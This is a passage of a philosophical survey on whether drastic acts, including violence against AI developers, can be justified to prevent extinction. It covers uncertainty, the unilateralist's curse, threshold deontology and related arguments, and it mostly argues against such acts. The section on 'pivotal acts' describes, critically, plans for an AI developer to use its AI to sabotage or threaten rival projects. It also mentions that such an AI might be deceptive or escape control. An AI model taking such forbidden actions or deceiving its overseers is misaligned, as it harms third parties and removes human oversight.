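The probabilities discussed so far were tiny but known. Under deep uncertainty, there are no well-grounded figures to compare with a threshold. Economists often call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) repeats an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could no doubt be pressed to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on that number.

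Sometimes knowing the range of possible benefits is enough to justify a measure. Sunstein points out that if a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they know nothing about where in that range the benefits fall. The same reasoning could in principle support a drastic measure. Suppose we knew that a measure that kills 100 people would lower the risk of extinction by between one in a million and one in a thousand. Even the smallest reduction would save 8,000 lives in expectation. But if the measure might also raise the risk, the range includes enormous losses as well as enormous gains, and we can't use this reasoning to decide whether to adopt it.

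Another idea is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein objects that this is arbitrary, because without information about the probabilities, we have no reason to think they are equal. The result also depends on how we list the possibilities. If we list only "the attack helps" and "the attack backfires", the probability that it backfires is one half, but adding "the attack changes nothing" lowers it to one third.

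### Maximin and the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is, roughly, the idea that we should guard against serious harm even before we can prove it will happen. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a modest version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some philosophers make the idea more exact with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

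Maximin needs no probabilities, only a ranking of outcomes, but as a general rule it is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of a choice between one option worth either 7 or 6 and another worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5, even though the second could be worth more than twice as much. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006, building on Rawls, that maximin is reasonable only when four conditions hold:

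1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thought that climate change plausibly met these conditions, since its effects might be catastrophic while the cost of stabilising emissions was manageable. The fourth condition excludes Pascal's mugger, but it also brings back some of the difficulty with cutoffs, because somebody has to decide which threats are realistic without knowing how probable they are.

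Sunstein objects that the second condition rarely holds for policies that people disagree about. If a precaution has almost no downside, we hardly need a special principle to recommend it. Rapid cuts in emissions would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty, and eliminating the worst risks of AI would sacrifice large gains in health and wealth. Sunstein also notes that two of the standard examples, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

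An older objection is more damaging to the case for drastic measures. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002) argues that there are risks on every side, so a person who tried to take precautions against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting. Suppose AI might destroy humanity if nobody stops it, but sabotage might also lead to extinction, perhaps by starting a war or by driving development into secret military programmes. The worst outcome is then the same either way, so maximin gives no reason to prefer sabotage unless the saboteur can show that extinction through sabotage is unrealistic. Gardiner's principle is therefore much better suited to a precaution that costs money than to one that might itself cause a catastrophe.

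Precautionary rules can also conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dying lake that people might save by adding iron acetate, which would harm the animals that drink from it. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment is needed and whether it would work.

| | Treatment would save the lake | Lake will recover anyway | Lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
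| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin guards against making things worse. It favors doing nothing, because the worst result is then −12, compared with −17 for adding iron acetate. Minimax regret is also cautious, but it guards against missing a chance to help. It compares each result with the best that was possible in the same circumstances and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Doing nothing could fall short by 7, if the treatment would have worked, while adding iron acetate could fall short by at most 5, so minimax regret favors adding it.

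Buchak, in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates two possible grounds for pessimism. One is that when we can't assign sharp probabilities, we should decide as if they were unfavourable. The other is that we should give worse outcomes extra weight even when we know their probabilities, as in Pettigrew's model. Neither settles whether to take a drastic measure. Pessimism about the danger is a reason to act, but applying the principle consistently means being pessimistic about the measure too, which is a reason not to act. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule or formula can capture what precaution requires, and looks to the varied practices of navigation instead.

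### Cluelessness about the long run

These rules assume that we can at least list an act's possible outcomes. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) argues that most of an act's effects are hidden from us. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who, out of pity, spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost anything we do slightly changes who meets whom and when children are conceived, and so changes which people exist for the rest of history. The effects we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total, so Lenman doubts that a consequentialist can have good grounds for calling any act right.

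Uncertainty about long-term effects seems to undermine the case for helping a stranger across the road as much as the case for blowing up a laboratory. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) separates two kinds of case. In the first, helping the stranger might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past, and we have no more reason to expect one than the other. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so the visible benefit can decide the matter. Greaves thinks the real difficulty arises in the second kind, when we have reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria affects population growth, and there are serious arguments both that this is good for later generations and that it is bad.

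Drastic measures against extinction are nearly always in this harder position. An attack on an AI company might frighten investors and slow dangerous work, or it might discredit peaceful critics and win the company sympathy. There are specific reasons on each side, so they don't cancel out the way the remote chance of a future tyrant does.

Greaves's example shows that cluelessness can be a problem for charitable giving as well as for drastic acts. But saving a child does definite good whatever happens in the long run, while sabotage does definite harm for the sake of effects that nobody can forecast. A strict consequentialist can't rely on this difference without explaining why foreseeable effects should count for more, since the unforeseeable ones may be far larger. Most other people can rely on it, because they think a guess about the distant future doesn't justify harming someone.

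Cluelessness also doesn't show that the drastic act is worse. On one common approach, a person who can't settle on a single probability considers a range of them, and one act is better than another only if it does better at every probability in the range. Sabotage and restraint may then both be permissible, because neither does better at every probability. Anyone who claims that restraint is required needs another reason.

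### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most widely discussed method, aircraft would spread reflective particles, or gases that form them, in the stratosphere. Volcanic eruptions show that the basic idea works: Mount Pinatubo's in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. But the particles would not remove carbon dioxide or stop the oceans becoming more acidic, and they might change rainfall in ways that harm some countries while helping others. Large-scale use would count as a drastic measure because it could severely harm people who never agreed to it.

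The case for geoengineering research is a lesser-evil argument. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen made the subject more respectable in 2006 when he called for research, arguing that efforts to cut emissions had largely failed. Gardiner's *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010) sets out the reasoning that Crutzen and others had made popular. Under this argument, cutting emissions would be best, but governments aren't doing enough. People may some day have to choose between catastrophic warming and geoengineering. Both would be bad, but geoengineering would be less bad, so we should begin research now to have it ready.

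Gardiner doesn't rule out that geoengineering could be the lesser evil, but objects that the argument treats the emergency as a natural disaster, when the countries that would prepare for it are causing it and could still prevent it. The argument also leaves out other ways of preparing, such as helping the people whom climate change will hurt most, and what we would owe future generations for leaving them such a choice. Worse, the promise of a technical rescue gives the present generation an excuse for further delay. Of the five premises, Gardiner is questioning the one that says nothing milder would work, because the main obstacle to the milder option is that the people making the argument expect not to take it.

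Stopping a programme could be as dangerous as starting it. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If a large programme ended suddenly, most of the warming it had offset would arrive within a decade or two. Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira estimated in 2007 that temperatures could then rise at up to twenty times the rate at the time, leaving ecosystems and farmers little chance to adapt.

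*Double Catastrophe* (2013), by Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra, describes how a war or pandemic might halt a geoengineering programme, so that rapid warming would strike a society already in ruins. The programme would then have reduced people's chances of surviving the original disaster.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this danger is smaller than it sounds. Countries would have a strong interest in keeping the programme going, could keep spare equipment in several places, and would have some months to restart before temperatures rose much. A programme that produced only slight cooling could stop without a severe shock, and a larger one could wind down gradually. These arguments seem convincing for an accident or a political quarrel, but less so for the global collapse that Baum and colleagues had in mind, which might destroy the spare equipment and kill the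 people who know how to use it.

By 2025 the dispute was largely about research. In May the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for work on climate cooling, including some small outdoor experiments. In June Florida banned geoengineering, as Tennessee had done a year earlier. In October Stardust, a company developing its own reflective particles, said it had raised $60 million. Meanwhile hundreds of academics had signed a call, first issued in 2022, for governments to agree not to use the technology or fund its development. They argue that no fair system for controlling it is possible and that research makes its use more likely. Supporters of research reply that a desperate government may use the technology anyway, and that it will do more damage if nobody has studied it first.

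## Why do many consequentialists reject drastic acts by individuals?

After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, a federal complaint alleged that the accused, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had intended to kill Altman. Fortune (2026) reports that a blog that appears to be Moreno-Gama's had predicted that AI would cause human extinction. Some critics said that the attack followed logically from that belief. Jordan Schachtel's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* (2026), in the newsletter Dossier, argues that people who expect extinction and reason as utilitarians have "no logical ceiling on justified action", because on their reasoning a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. Schachtel grants that they sincerely condemn violence, but asks what they will recommend if petitions and democracy fail.

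Other critics doubt that people who fear AI but reject violence are sincere. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) collects posts that call people who fear AI cowards or frauds because they haven't attacked anyone. Such people look dangerous if they endorse violence and insincere if they condemn it. Some people even conclude that AI can't threaten humanity, because believing that it did would justify violence. Yudkowsky ridicules this argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Whether a technology can kill everyone doesn't depend on what people might do if they believed it could.

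People who make the charge of inconsistency draw the conclusion of the argument for drastic measures from its first two premises alone. Someone can be certain that a catastrophe is coming and still deny that an attack would make it less likely. Schachtel asks what happens when lawful methods fail. Their failure would support the fourth premise, that nothing milder works, but not the third, that the drastic measure does work. Yudkowsky compares the situation to that of a parent whose child may have terminal cancer. Killing puppies would not cure the child, however sure the parent is of the diagnosis.

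A commenter on the essay objects that the comparison is unlikely to persuade anyone tempted by violence, because nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas an attacker thinks AI executives are helping to cause extinction. Schachtel is right that consequentialism doesn't rule out any kind of act in advance, so a consequentialist who rejects violence needs reasons based on facts about human judgment, the AI industry and how other people would react.

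### Rules for people who cannot trust their own judgment

The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave the best-known account of why a consequentialist should usually follow rules. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he distinguished two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as the one against killing, without calculating the results. At the critical level, they work out which principles would have the best results if people held them, and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias towards itself, who could always work out the right act. Humans have limited knowledge and are biased towards themselves, so Hare thought they should do most of their moral thinking at the intuitive level.

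Rule consequentialism is stricter than Hare's theory. It says that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, even when breaking them would do more good on that occasion. On Hare's theory, breaking the rules in such a case might be right, but a person who did so based on their own calculation would usually be making a mistake, because they can't tell real exceptions from false ones.

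Yudkowsky made a similar argument in October 2008, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He suggested that people evolved to see themselves as morally better than whoever holds power, and then to be corrupted once they take power themselves. They sincerely believe they are acting for the good of the tribe, but other evolved tendencies lead them to act in ways that benefit themselves. If human brains are "corrupted hardware" in this sense, feeling that it would be right to seize power is poor evidence that it is.

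His remedy is a seemingly contradictory rule that, for the tribe's own sake, nobody may commit murder, even when it would benefit the tribe. He thought it unwise to say only that people shouldn't murder when it *seems* to benefit the tribe, because everyone would reply that in their case it really does. He also mentioned that he doesn't steal from banks to fund altruistic projects, an example that looks apt after the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had promised to give away his fortune.

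A person's feeling that killing is justified can be very misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that killing for the greater good is justified in one of every 1,000 situations in which someone considers it. A fairly good judge recognises 90% of the justified cases and mistakes only 5% of the others for justified ones. Over 1,000 situations, the judge will on average recognise 0.9 justified cases and mistake about 50 unjustified cases for justified ones. When killing seems justified to this person, the chance that it is justified is therefore less than 2%. If bias raises the error rate from 5% to 20%, the chance falls below 0.5%.

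With extinction at stake, however, even a 2% chance of being right might be worth taking if the mistaken killings did only limited harm. The argument from bias therefore supports a firm rule against violence only if mistaken attacks can do harm on a similar scale, for example by making extinction more likely.

It is also unclear whether the bias favours violence. Yudkowsky's evolutionary story is speculative and concerns revolutionaries who gain power, while an attacker today can expect a long prison sentence. Attackers may want admiration or a sense of importance, but people who don't act have motives too, and may overrate arguments that excuse them from making sacrifices. Yudkowsky accepts that the argument depends on the direction of the error. He wrote that creatures who exaggerated the harm their selfish acts do to others would need the opposite rule, "the ends do not prohibit the means".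 Overconfidence seems the more dangerous error when someone is considering killing, but this is less obvious for leaking a document or blocking a door.

One version of the argument doesn't assume that people are biased. Even a fair-minded person can't predict the effects of an assassination, which depend on how governments, companies and the public react, and so may do better by following a rule.

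Philosophers often rule out such doubts by stipulation. In one familiar example, someone can save five people from a runaway train only by pushing one person in front of it, and knows for certain that this will work. Yudkowsky considered replying that no human could be that certain, but thought this was a dodge, since real legal systems also have to accept jailing some innocent people to catch the guilty. He allowed that a well-designed AI without human biases might be right to push the one person, so he didn't regard the prohibition as right in itself. He called his position "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up".

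### The unilateralist's curse

When many people can each take the same drastic step alone, the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable estimate of its effects. That estimate is likely to be too favourable, even if people's errors are random rather than biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty countries that could each start solar geoengineering alone. Nineteen decide that the drawbacks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead, which affects the whole world.

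In their model, N people each estimate the value of an act that would affect everyone. V is the act's true value, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each estimate equals V plus a random error, and each person acts if their own estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is less than x, the probability that at least one person carries out a harmful act is:

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

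Suppose an act's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the act worthwhile. If ten people judge independently, there is an 82% chance that at least one will do it. The table also shows a much worse act, with a true value of −3, which only about one person in 740 would misjudge.

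| People able to act | Chance that someone acts, true value −1 | Chance that someone acts, true value −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 74% |

Everyone in the model wants what is best for all, and their estimates are right on average. The last row matters most for violence, because so many people are physically able to commit it that someone may do so even if almost all of them judge it correctly.

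Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They suggest several ways to follow it, including sharing evidence and reasoning, though people may still disagree afterwards. Another is for each person to re-estimate the act's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it harmful. Bidders at auctions face the same problem, since the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize, and sensible bidders lower their bids to allow for this.

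In a version of the model where true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy is for each of four people to act only if their estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. This cuts the chance that someone carries out an act with a true value of −1 from 50% to about 9%. The drawback is fairly small, since the chance that someone carries out an act with a true value of +1 is still 94%.

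The simplest remedy is to leave the decision to the group, by obeying the law, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. People can still believe that the majority is wrong, as long as they don't act on that belief. In the model, if ten people act only when at least six of them approve, they will carry out the act worth −1 about 0.2% of the time, compared with 82% when each decides alone.

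Real groups would do worse, because their members' errors aren't independent. Ten people who read the same websites may all make the same mistake. If their errors always coincided, all ten would be wrong 16% of the time. That would remove the curse, but also the benefit of voting. Unanimity among a small group of committed activists is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect, which for most drastic measures would include the intended victims.

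A person considering violence can hardly organise a vote on it, but they can see that nearly everyone who shares their fear has decided against it. This is weaker evidence against violence if the others are just afraid of prison, though many of them have also argued publicly that violence would make things worse.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that many advances came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed, a point Bostrom and colleagues had partly conceded. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.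 They add that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. These replies allow for some lone dissent, and the case for it seems much stronger for publishing information than for killing people. But the model assumes that an act is harmful and shows how easily someone will mistake it for a good one, so it doesn't establish that violence is harmful.

AI companies may be under the same curse, since the most optimistic developer can go ahead even when all the others think a system is too dangerous to build. This doesn't excuse sabotage. Bostrom and colleagues apply their principle equally to people who start a project alone and people who wreck one alone, because a lone saboteur lets the most pessimistic view decide for everybody. They recommend deciding collectively in both cases.

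### Would stopping one developer achieve anything?

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky mainly argues that an attack on one person or company could not stop AI. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used. If a researcher died just before making an important discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later, and AI would keep advancing.

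Yudkowsky argues that in some campaigns, each small victory does a proportionate amount of good. Stopping one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air even if all the others continue. But if superhuman AI built anywhere would kill everyone, stopping 5% of AI research doesn't save 5% of the people, because everyone still dies slightly later. The delay would be less than 5%, since researchers work in parallel. Yudkowsky concludes that only a ban that applies everywhere would help, and that only states can enforce one. In his view, people who feared nuclear war after 1945 understood this kind of problem, and worked for international controls rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove how worried they were.

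Several readers objected that delay is valuable in itself. They have a point, especially against a consequentialist. If extinction is certain, postponing it by one day gives 8 billion people one more day each, or about 22 million years of life in total. A commenter on nablatheta's blog post *Terrorism is bad actually* asks whether violence might at least give the people one loves another month or two of normal life.

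Delay could be worth even more to someone who thinks the outcome is still open, because governments might use the time to agree on a treaty, or researchers to make AI safe. If a month's delay added a tenth of a percentage point to their chance of success, it would save 8 million lives in expectation. So the futility argument is weaker for people who are less certain of doom.

But all of this assumes that the attack causes a delay and changes nothing else. If it caused a month's delay but also made a treaty less likely by 0.2 percentage points, the net result would be an expected loss of 8 million lives. The companies might also speed up, in which case there would be no delay. And if AI turned out to be safe, a delay could cause deaths by postponing the medical advances that AI's supporters expect. The value of delay is therefore a reason to reject the claim that an attack would achieve nothing,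 but it doesn't show that an attack would do more good than harm.

Another objection is that an act can be useless alone but effective as part of a larger effort. One voter or protester rarely changes anything, but we don't consider elections and protests pointless. If one attack fails because other developers remain, someone might argue for attacking many of them, and add that fear could deter people who were never attacked. A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that small secret groups have sometimes had advantages over powerful states.

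Violence on a scale that could stop AI altogether would be much harder to organise than a lawful campaign. Many people would have to be willing to kill or destroy, and all of them would have to keep the plan secret. A campaign for a treaty can recruit openly, survive the loss of members and make progress through smaller laws. Violent groups can't grow as gradually, because after the first attacks companies would improve their security and the police would get involved. These groups would also be opposed by the United States, China and any other government that wanted to protect its AI industry. People who think an international ban is politically impossible should therefore think a successful campaign of violence even less likely. This argument seems convincing against attempts to stop AI altogether, but violence could still cause some delay, so the case against violence also depends on how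 people would react.

### How an attack might raise the risk

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts more than a dozen ways violence would backfire, many of them involving AI companies. Executives who feared for their lives might hurry to finish their systems, hoping that a technological lead would protect them. They might also keep more research secret, cancel outside audits and treat employees who raised concerns as security threats. The victims' colleagues would probably become more united and defensive. Researchers who care about safety might avoid the field because of its association with violence, leaving less cautious people to make the decisions.

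Governments might react just as badly, by treating AI safety as a matter for the security services and discussing it in private. Politicians might refuse to meet anyone the public associated with the attackers, and banks and websites might stop serving lawful organisations. The essay also predicts that China would break off contact with a movement that used violence, which would make an international agreement less likely. An attack on computing equipment could also hurt people directly, because hospitals and emergency services rely on some of the same facilities. The essay argues that even if extinction were already 98% likely, an increase to 99% would be a terrible loss, because with 8 billion people alive it would mean 80 million more deaths in expectation.

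After the attack on Altman's home, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out another danger. According to a summary in The AI Daily Brief (2026), he argued that killing in the name of a cause makes leaders who support the cause feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. A politician who was about to back a ban might decide against it.

The blogger nablatheta thinks much of this backlash exists for a good reason. Many people in history have believed they were saving the world, and although a few were right, a society in which all of them used violence would be a disaster. Societies therefore do more than imprison people who commit political violence. Sympathisers also turn against the cause and listen more closely to the victims. If this is how it works, attackers can't avoid the backlash by choosing a better cause, because its purpose is to deter everyone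 who thinks their cause justifies violence.

Yudkowsky also notes that some "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, taunt their opponents for being too timid to use violence. He argues that they wouldn't do this unless they expected violence to help their own side. This is rather weak evidence, since such a taunt can be a joke or just a way to make an opponent look like a hypocrite. A commenter says that one of the posts Yudkowsky quoted was a joke making the same point as his essay.

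The predictions in *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* need similar caution. Most are plausible stories without data, and several describe the same loss of public trust in different words, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. The author admits leaving out the best case for violence, for fear that readers would take it out of context. One commenter points out that supporters of terrorism are unlikely to come forward and correct errors. Another argues that a violent faction would stay separate from the mainstream, as radical environmental groups have done with little effect on ordinary climate activism.

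How often violence backfires is a question for research on past movements. But a person planning an attack also needs evidence that it would do good, and uncertainty about a backlash is not such evidence.

### Private plans to halt every rival

The futility argument doesn't apply to someone who could stop every AI project at once. A developer that built a safe and extremely capable AI before anyone else might be able to do this. People who worry about extinction call such a decisive intervention a "pivotal act". The argument for planning one is that even if the first developer's AI is safe, somebody will eventually build an unsafe one unless all the other projects stop. On this view, the first developer should use its AI to shut them down, by sabotage or threats if necessary.

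Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticised such plans in 2022. He agreed that advanced AI could cause extinction and that somebody would probably build an unsafe system if the world allowed it, but denied that a developer would have to stop its rivals itself. Long before it could overpower them, the developer would probably have AI with other surprising abilities. It could demonstrate these to influential people outside the industry who had thought them impossible, and those people could help to bring in regulation. People who argue for a pivotal act overlook this because they assume that only the developer could act.

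Critch also argued that the plan would do harm before anyone carried it out. A company that intended to attack its rivals would need employees who were comfortable with that, and other organisations would find such people hard to work with. As the company grew, its staff would distrust one another. Some would leave and talk, and the rivals would learn that the company was willing to invade their property, which would give them more reason to race ahead and take risks. If the company got a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them, and the AI might be deceptive.

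Critch thought humanity should develop ways to shut down an AI that had escaped control, by disabling its hardware in an emergency, but objected to AI developers giving themselves that job. This objection concerns who should act, and it fits the arguments about bias and the unilateralist's curse. A company that concludes it must take control of a technology for the good of humanity is reaching the kind of conclusion Yudkowsky warned about in 2008. Yudkowsky's exception for a well-designed AI wouldn't help the company, since people would still decide to build the AI for this purpose.

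Critch's argument is weakest where it assumes that outsiders will respond in time. Governments may see the demonstration and decide to race instead. A developer might then believe that it had to choose between a pivotal act and extinction. Critch's points about distrust would still count against planning such an act years in advance, since the distrust could help bring that situation about. They have less force for a company already facing that choice.

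### What if violence worked?

Critics have noticed that all of these arguments depend on facts. According to The AI Daily Brief, an accelerationist account on X complained after the attack on Altman's home that people who fear extinction mostly condemn violence because it is ineffective, and that this is different from not wanting it. Someone who rejects murder only because it wouldn't work seems ready to reconsider if they come to believe it would work.

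Mowshowitz answers that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. He says people talk about its ineffectiveness because nearly everyone already accepts that it is immoral, so only the practical point needs explaining. He finds it absurd to demand that they also volunteer that they would condemn violence if it worked. This is a fair defence of most of the people accused, who may well have unstated moral objections. But it doesn't help a strict consequentialist, for whom only an act's results can make it wrong.

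A consequentialist can give a firmer answer than "it wouldn't work". According to a commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, when someone asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI, he denied having said so and linked to his 2008 essay. The essay's rule against murder for the common good still applies when a particular attack looks promising, because the rule is meant to stop people acting on that impression. Evidence that people in general had become good at recognising when murder serves the common good would undermine the rule. The argument that an attack wouldn't work is much easier to overturn, since it would fail if AI development came to depend on a single irreplaceable company.

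Trust is another reason for firmness. People can't cooperate with someone who will turn on them whenever a calculation favors it, and dealing with a threat to everyone would take a lot of cooperation. A consequentialist can therefore think that being someone who never considers murder has good results.

But this answer makes the critics' suspicion harder to dispel. If it is useful for others to believe that you would never use violence, it is useful to say so whether or not it is true. Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian philosopher of the late nineteenth century, accepted that it could sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to recommend openly. A consequentialist can reply that secrets come out and that a reputation for honesty is worth protecting, but these facts might change too.

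Knutsson's objection to training people never to consider mass killing also applies here. An attack that prevented extinction while doing little harm would still be right by the strict consequentialist's standard, even if no one could know this well enough to be justified in relying on it. Many people who reject violence don't accept that such an attack would be right. nablatheta mentions "the obvious deontological reason" against terrorism before giving the practical ones, and a commenter replies that the deontological reason is the only real one.

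## Can a moral prohibition give way to prevent a probable catastrophe?

Deontologists think an innocent person has a right not to be killed, even when others would gain from the death. But they disagree about whether a large enough gain could justify the killing despite that right. Those who think it could must also decide whether a chance of that gain is enough. Anyone who killed in the hope of preventing human extinction would have only such a chance.

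"Innocent" here means having done nothing to lose the right not to be killed. An attacker may lose that right through their own conduct, and philosophers call someone who has lost it liable. The constraint protects everyone who still has the right.

### Prohibitions without exceptions

Absolutists hold that some moral constraints never give way. Immanuel Kant wrote that if justice perished, human life on earth would have no value. In 1956 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree because he had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Truman's defenders said the bombs had saved many lives by ending the war. Anscombe replied that killing innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. She also held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit (Huemer, 2010, *Lexical Priority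 and the Problem of Risk*), and that anyone who even treated this as an open question showed a corrupt mind.

Catholic moral theology also holds that no purpose can justify certain acts, a doctrine Pope John Paul II restated in the 1993 encyclical *Veritatis Splendor*. Catholic writers developed the doctrine of double effect to settle what such prohibitions cover. Under this doctrine, nobody may intend an innocent person's death, either as a goal or as a means. But a person may do an otherwise acceptable act, foreseeing that it will cause such a death as a side effect, if the good it does is great enough. The doctrine can therefore allow a pilot who expects some civilian deaths to bomb a military target, but not to target the civilians.

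An absolutist can accept some drastic measures. They could never approve of killing a scientist to stop a dangerous project, because the plan depends on the scientist's death. They might approve of damaging the project's equipment at some risk to a guard, because the guard's death would not help the plan succeed. Critics think this distinction is easy to abuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes the worry that people can get round a prohibition by finding another purpose for the same act. For example, a saboteur who is practically certain that the guard will die could claim that they only wanted to break the machines, which is a poor defence.

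The best-known objection to absolutism is that following it can mean letting a disaster happen. Suppose a hidden nuclear bomb will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Absolutists must say that the torture would still be wrong, and many people conclude that absolutism is false.

An absolutist about torture could draw on John Taurek, who argued in 1977 that two deaths are not worse than one, because each person suffers only their own. On this view, nobody suffers a million deaths, so there is no catastrophe to weigh against the torture. But then we would also have no reason to save five people rather than one, even when saving the five breaks no moral prohibition, and it would be hard to explain why extinction is worse than a single death. An absolutist does better to admit that a million deaths would be a terrible loss and insist that the person who refuses to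 torture has not killed anyone.

### Prohibitions with a threshold

Threshold deontologists think moral constraints bind until enough is at stake. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) reports that the legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself one in a 1989 article on torture. Moore thinks it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two or three others, but permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if enough people are in danger. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher who doubts that there are any constraints, calls this position moderate deontology.

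Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished *infringing* a right, which means acting against it, from *violating* it, which means doing so wrongly. Someone who kills one person to save a city might infringe the victim's right without violating it. The victim still had the right, which helps explain why the killer might owe the victim's family something afterwards.

Some threshold deontologists use the same threshold for every wrong, while others raise it for more serious wrongs. *Deontological Ethics* gives the example that less should have to be at stake to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The second approach is better suited to drastic measures, since almost everyone would trespass to save one life but hardly anyone would murder to save two.

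The theory also leaves unclear how to weigh killings against lives saved once the threshold is passed. Suppose that saving 1,000 lives justifies killing one person, and that all 8 billion people are in danger. If ordinary consequentialist reasoning applies above the threshold, killing 7 billion people to save the remaining billion would be permissible. If each killing still counts as much as 1,000 other deaths, the limit is about 8 million killings. Defenders of the theory who agree about the threshold therefore disagree about how many killings are permissible.

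### The thousandth person

Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher, argues that deontologists have no principled reason to set the threshold at 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000, and that any threshold has strange effects. Suppose killing an innocent person to save others is permissible only when at least 1,000 people are in danger. If 999 are in danger, nobody may kill to save them. But if someone drags one more person into danger, it becomes permissible to kill the innocent person and save everybody else, including the one who was safe to begin with. Similarly, if 1,000 people are in danger and a lifeguard rescues one, killing is no longer permissible and the other 999 will die.

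A threshold deontologist could refuse to count anyone whom the killer had endangered to reach the threshold. That would prevent deliberate manipulation, but a stranger who wandered into danger by accident would still count, and could raise the total enough to justify killing the innocent person.

A better reply is to give killing a fixed weight instead of switching the constraint off. Suppose killing one person counts as much as 1,000 other deaths. Leaving the 999 to die counts as 999 deaths. Dragging in another person and then killing the innocent one counts as 1,000, so the plan as a whole is worse than doing nothing. But this looks like consequentialism with a heavy penalty for killing. *Deontological Ethics* reports an argument that a threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong always gives the same verdicts as such a theory.

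The threshold could also be vague. No single coin makes a poor person rich, yet some people are rich and others are poor. If it is unclear across a wide range whether killing is justified, adding one person never clearly changes the verdict. This seems a reasonable answer to the objection that the threshold is arbitrary, though it gives little help to someone who has to decide within that range.

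Alexander also makes a deeper complaint, that people become "expendable resources" once enough lives depend on sacrificing them. If respect for a person forbids killing them to benefit others, why would it allow the killing when more people benefit? Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, answers by comparing two people. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, can save 10,000 lives by giving a million dollars to charity. Janik can save 10,001 people from a bomb, but only by killing an innocent bystander, because the device that would disarm it is inside the bystander's body. Each would save a net 10,000 lives, and Johnson supposes that both ought to act.

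Claudia can do so with pride and excitement, but we would be disturbed if Janik did. He should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, a mix of guilt, anguish and some pride at having done what was necessary. Johnson takes this as a sign that the constraint still applies to Janik, although he is right to infringe it.

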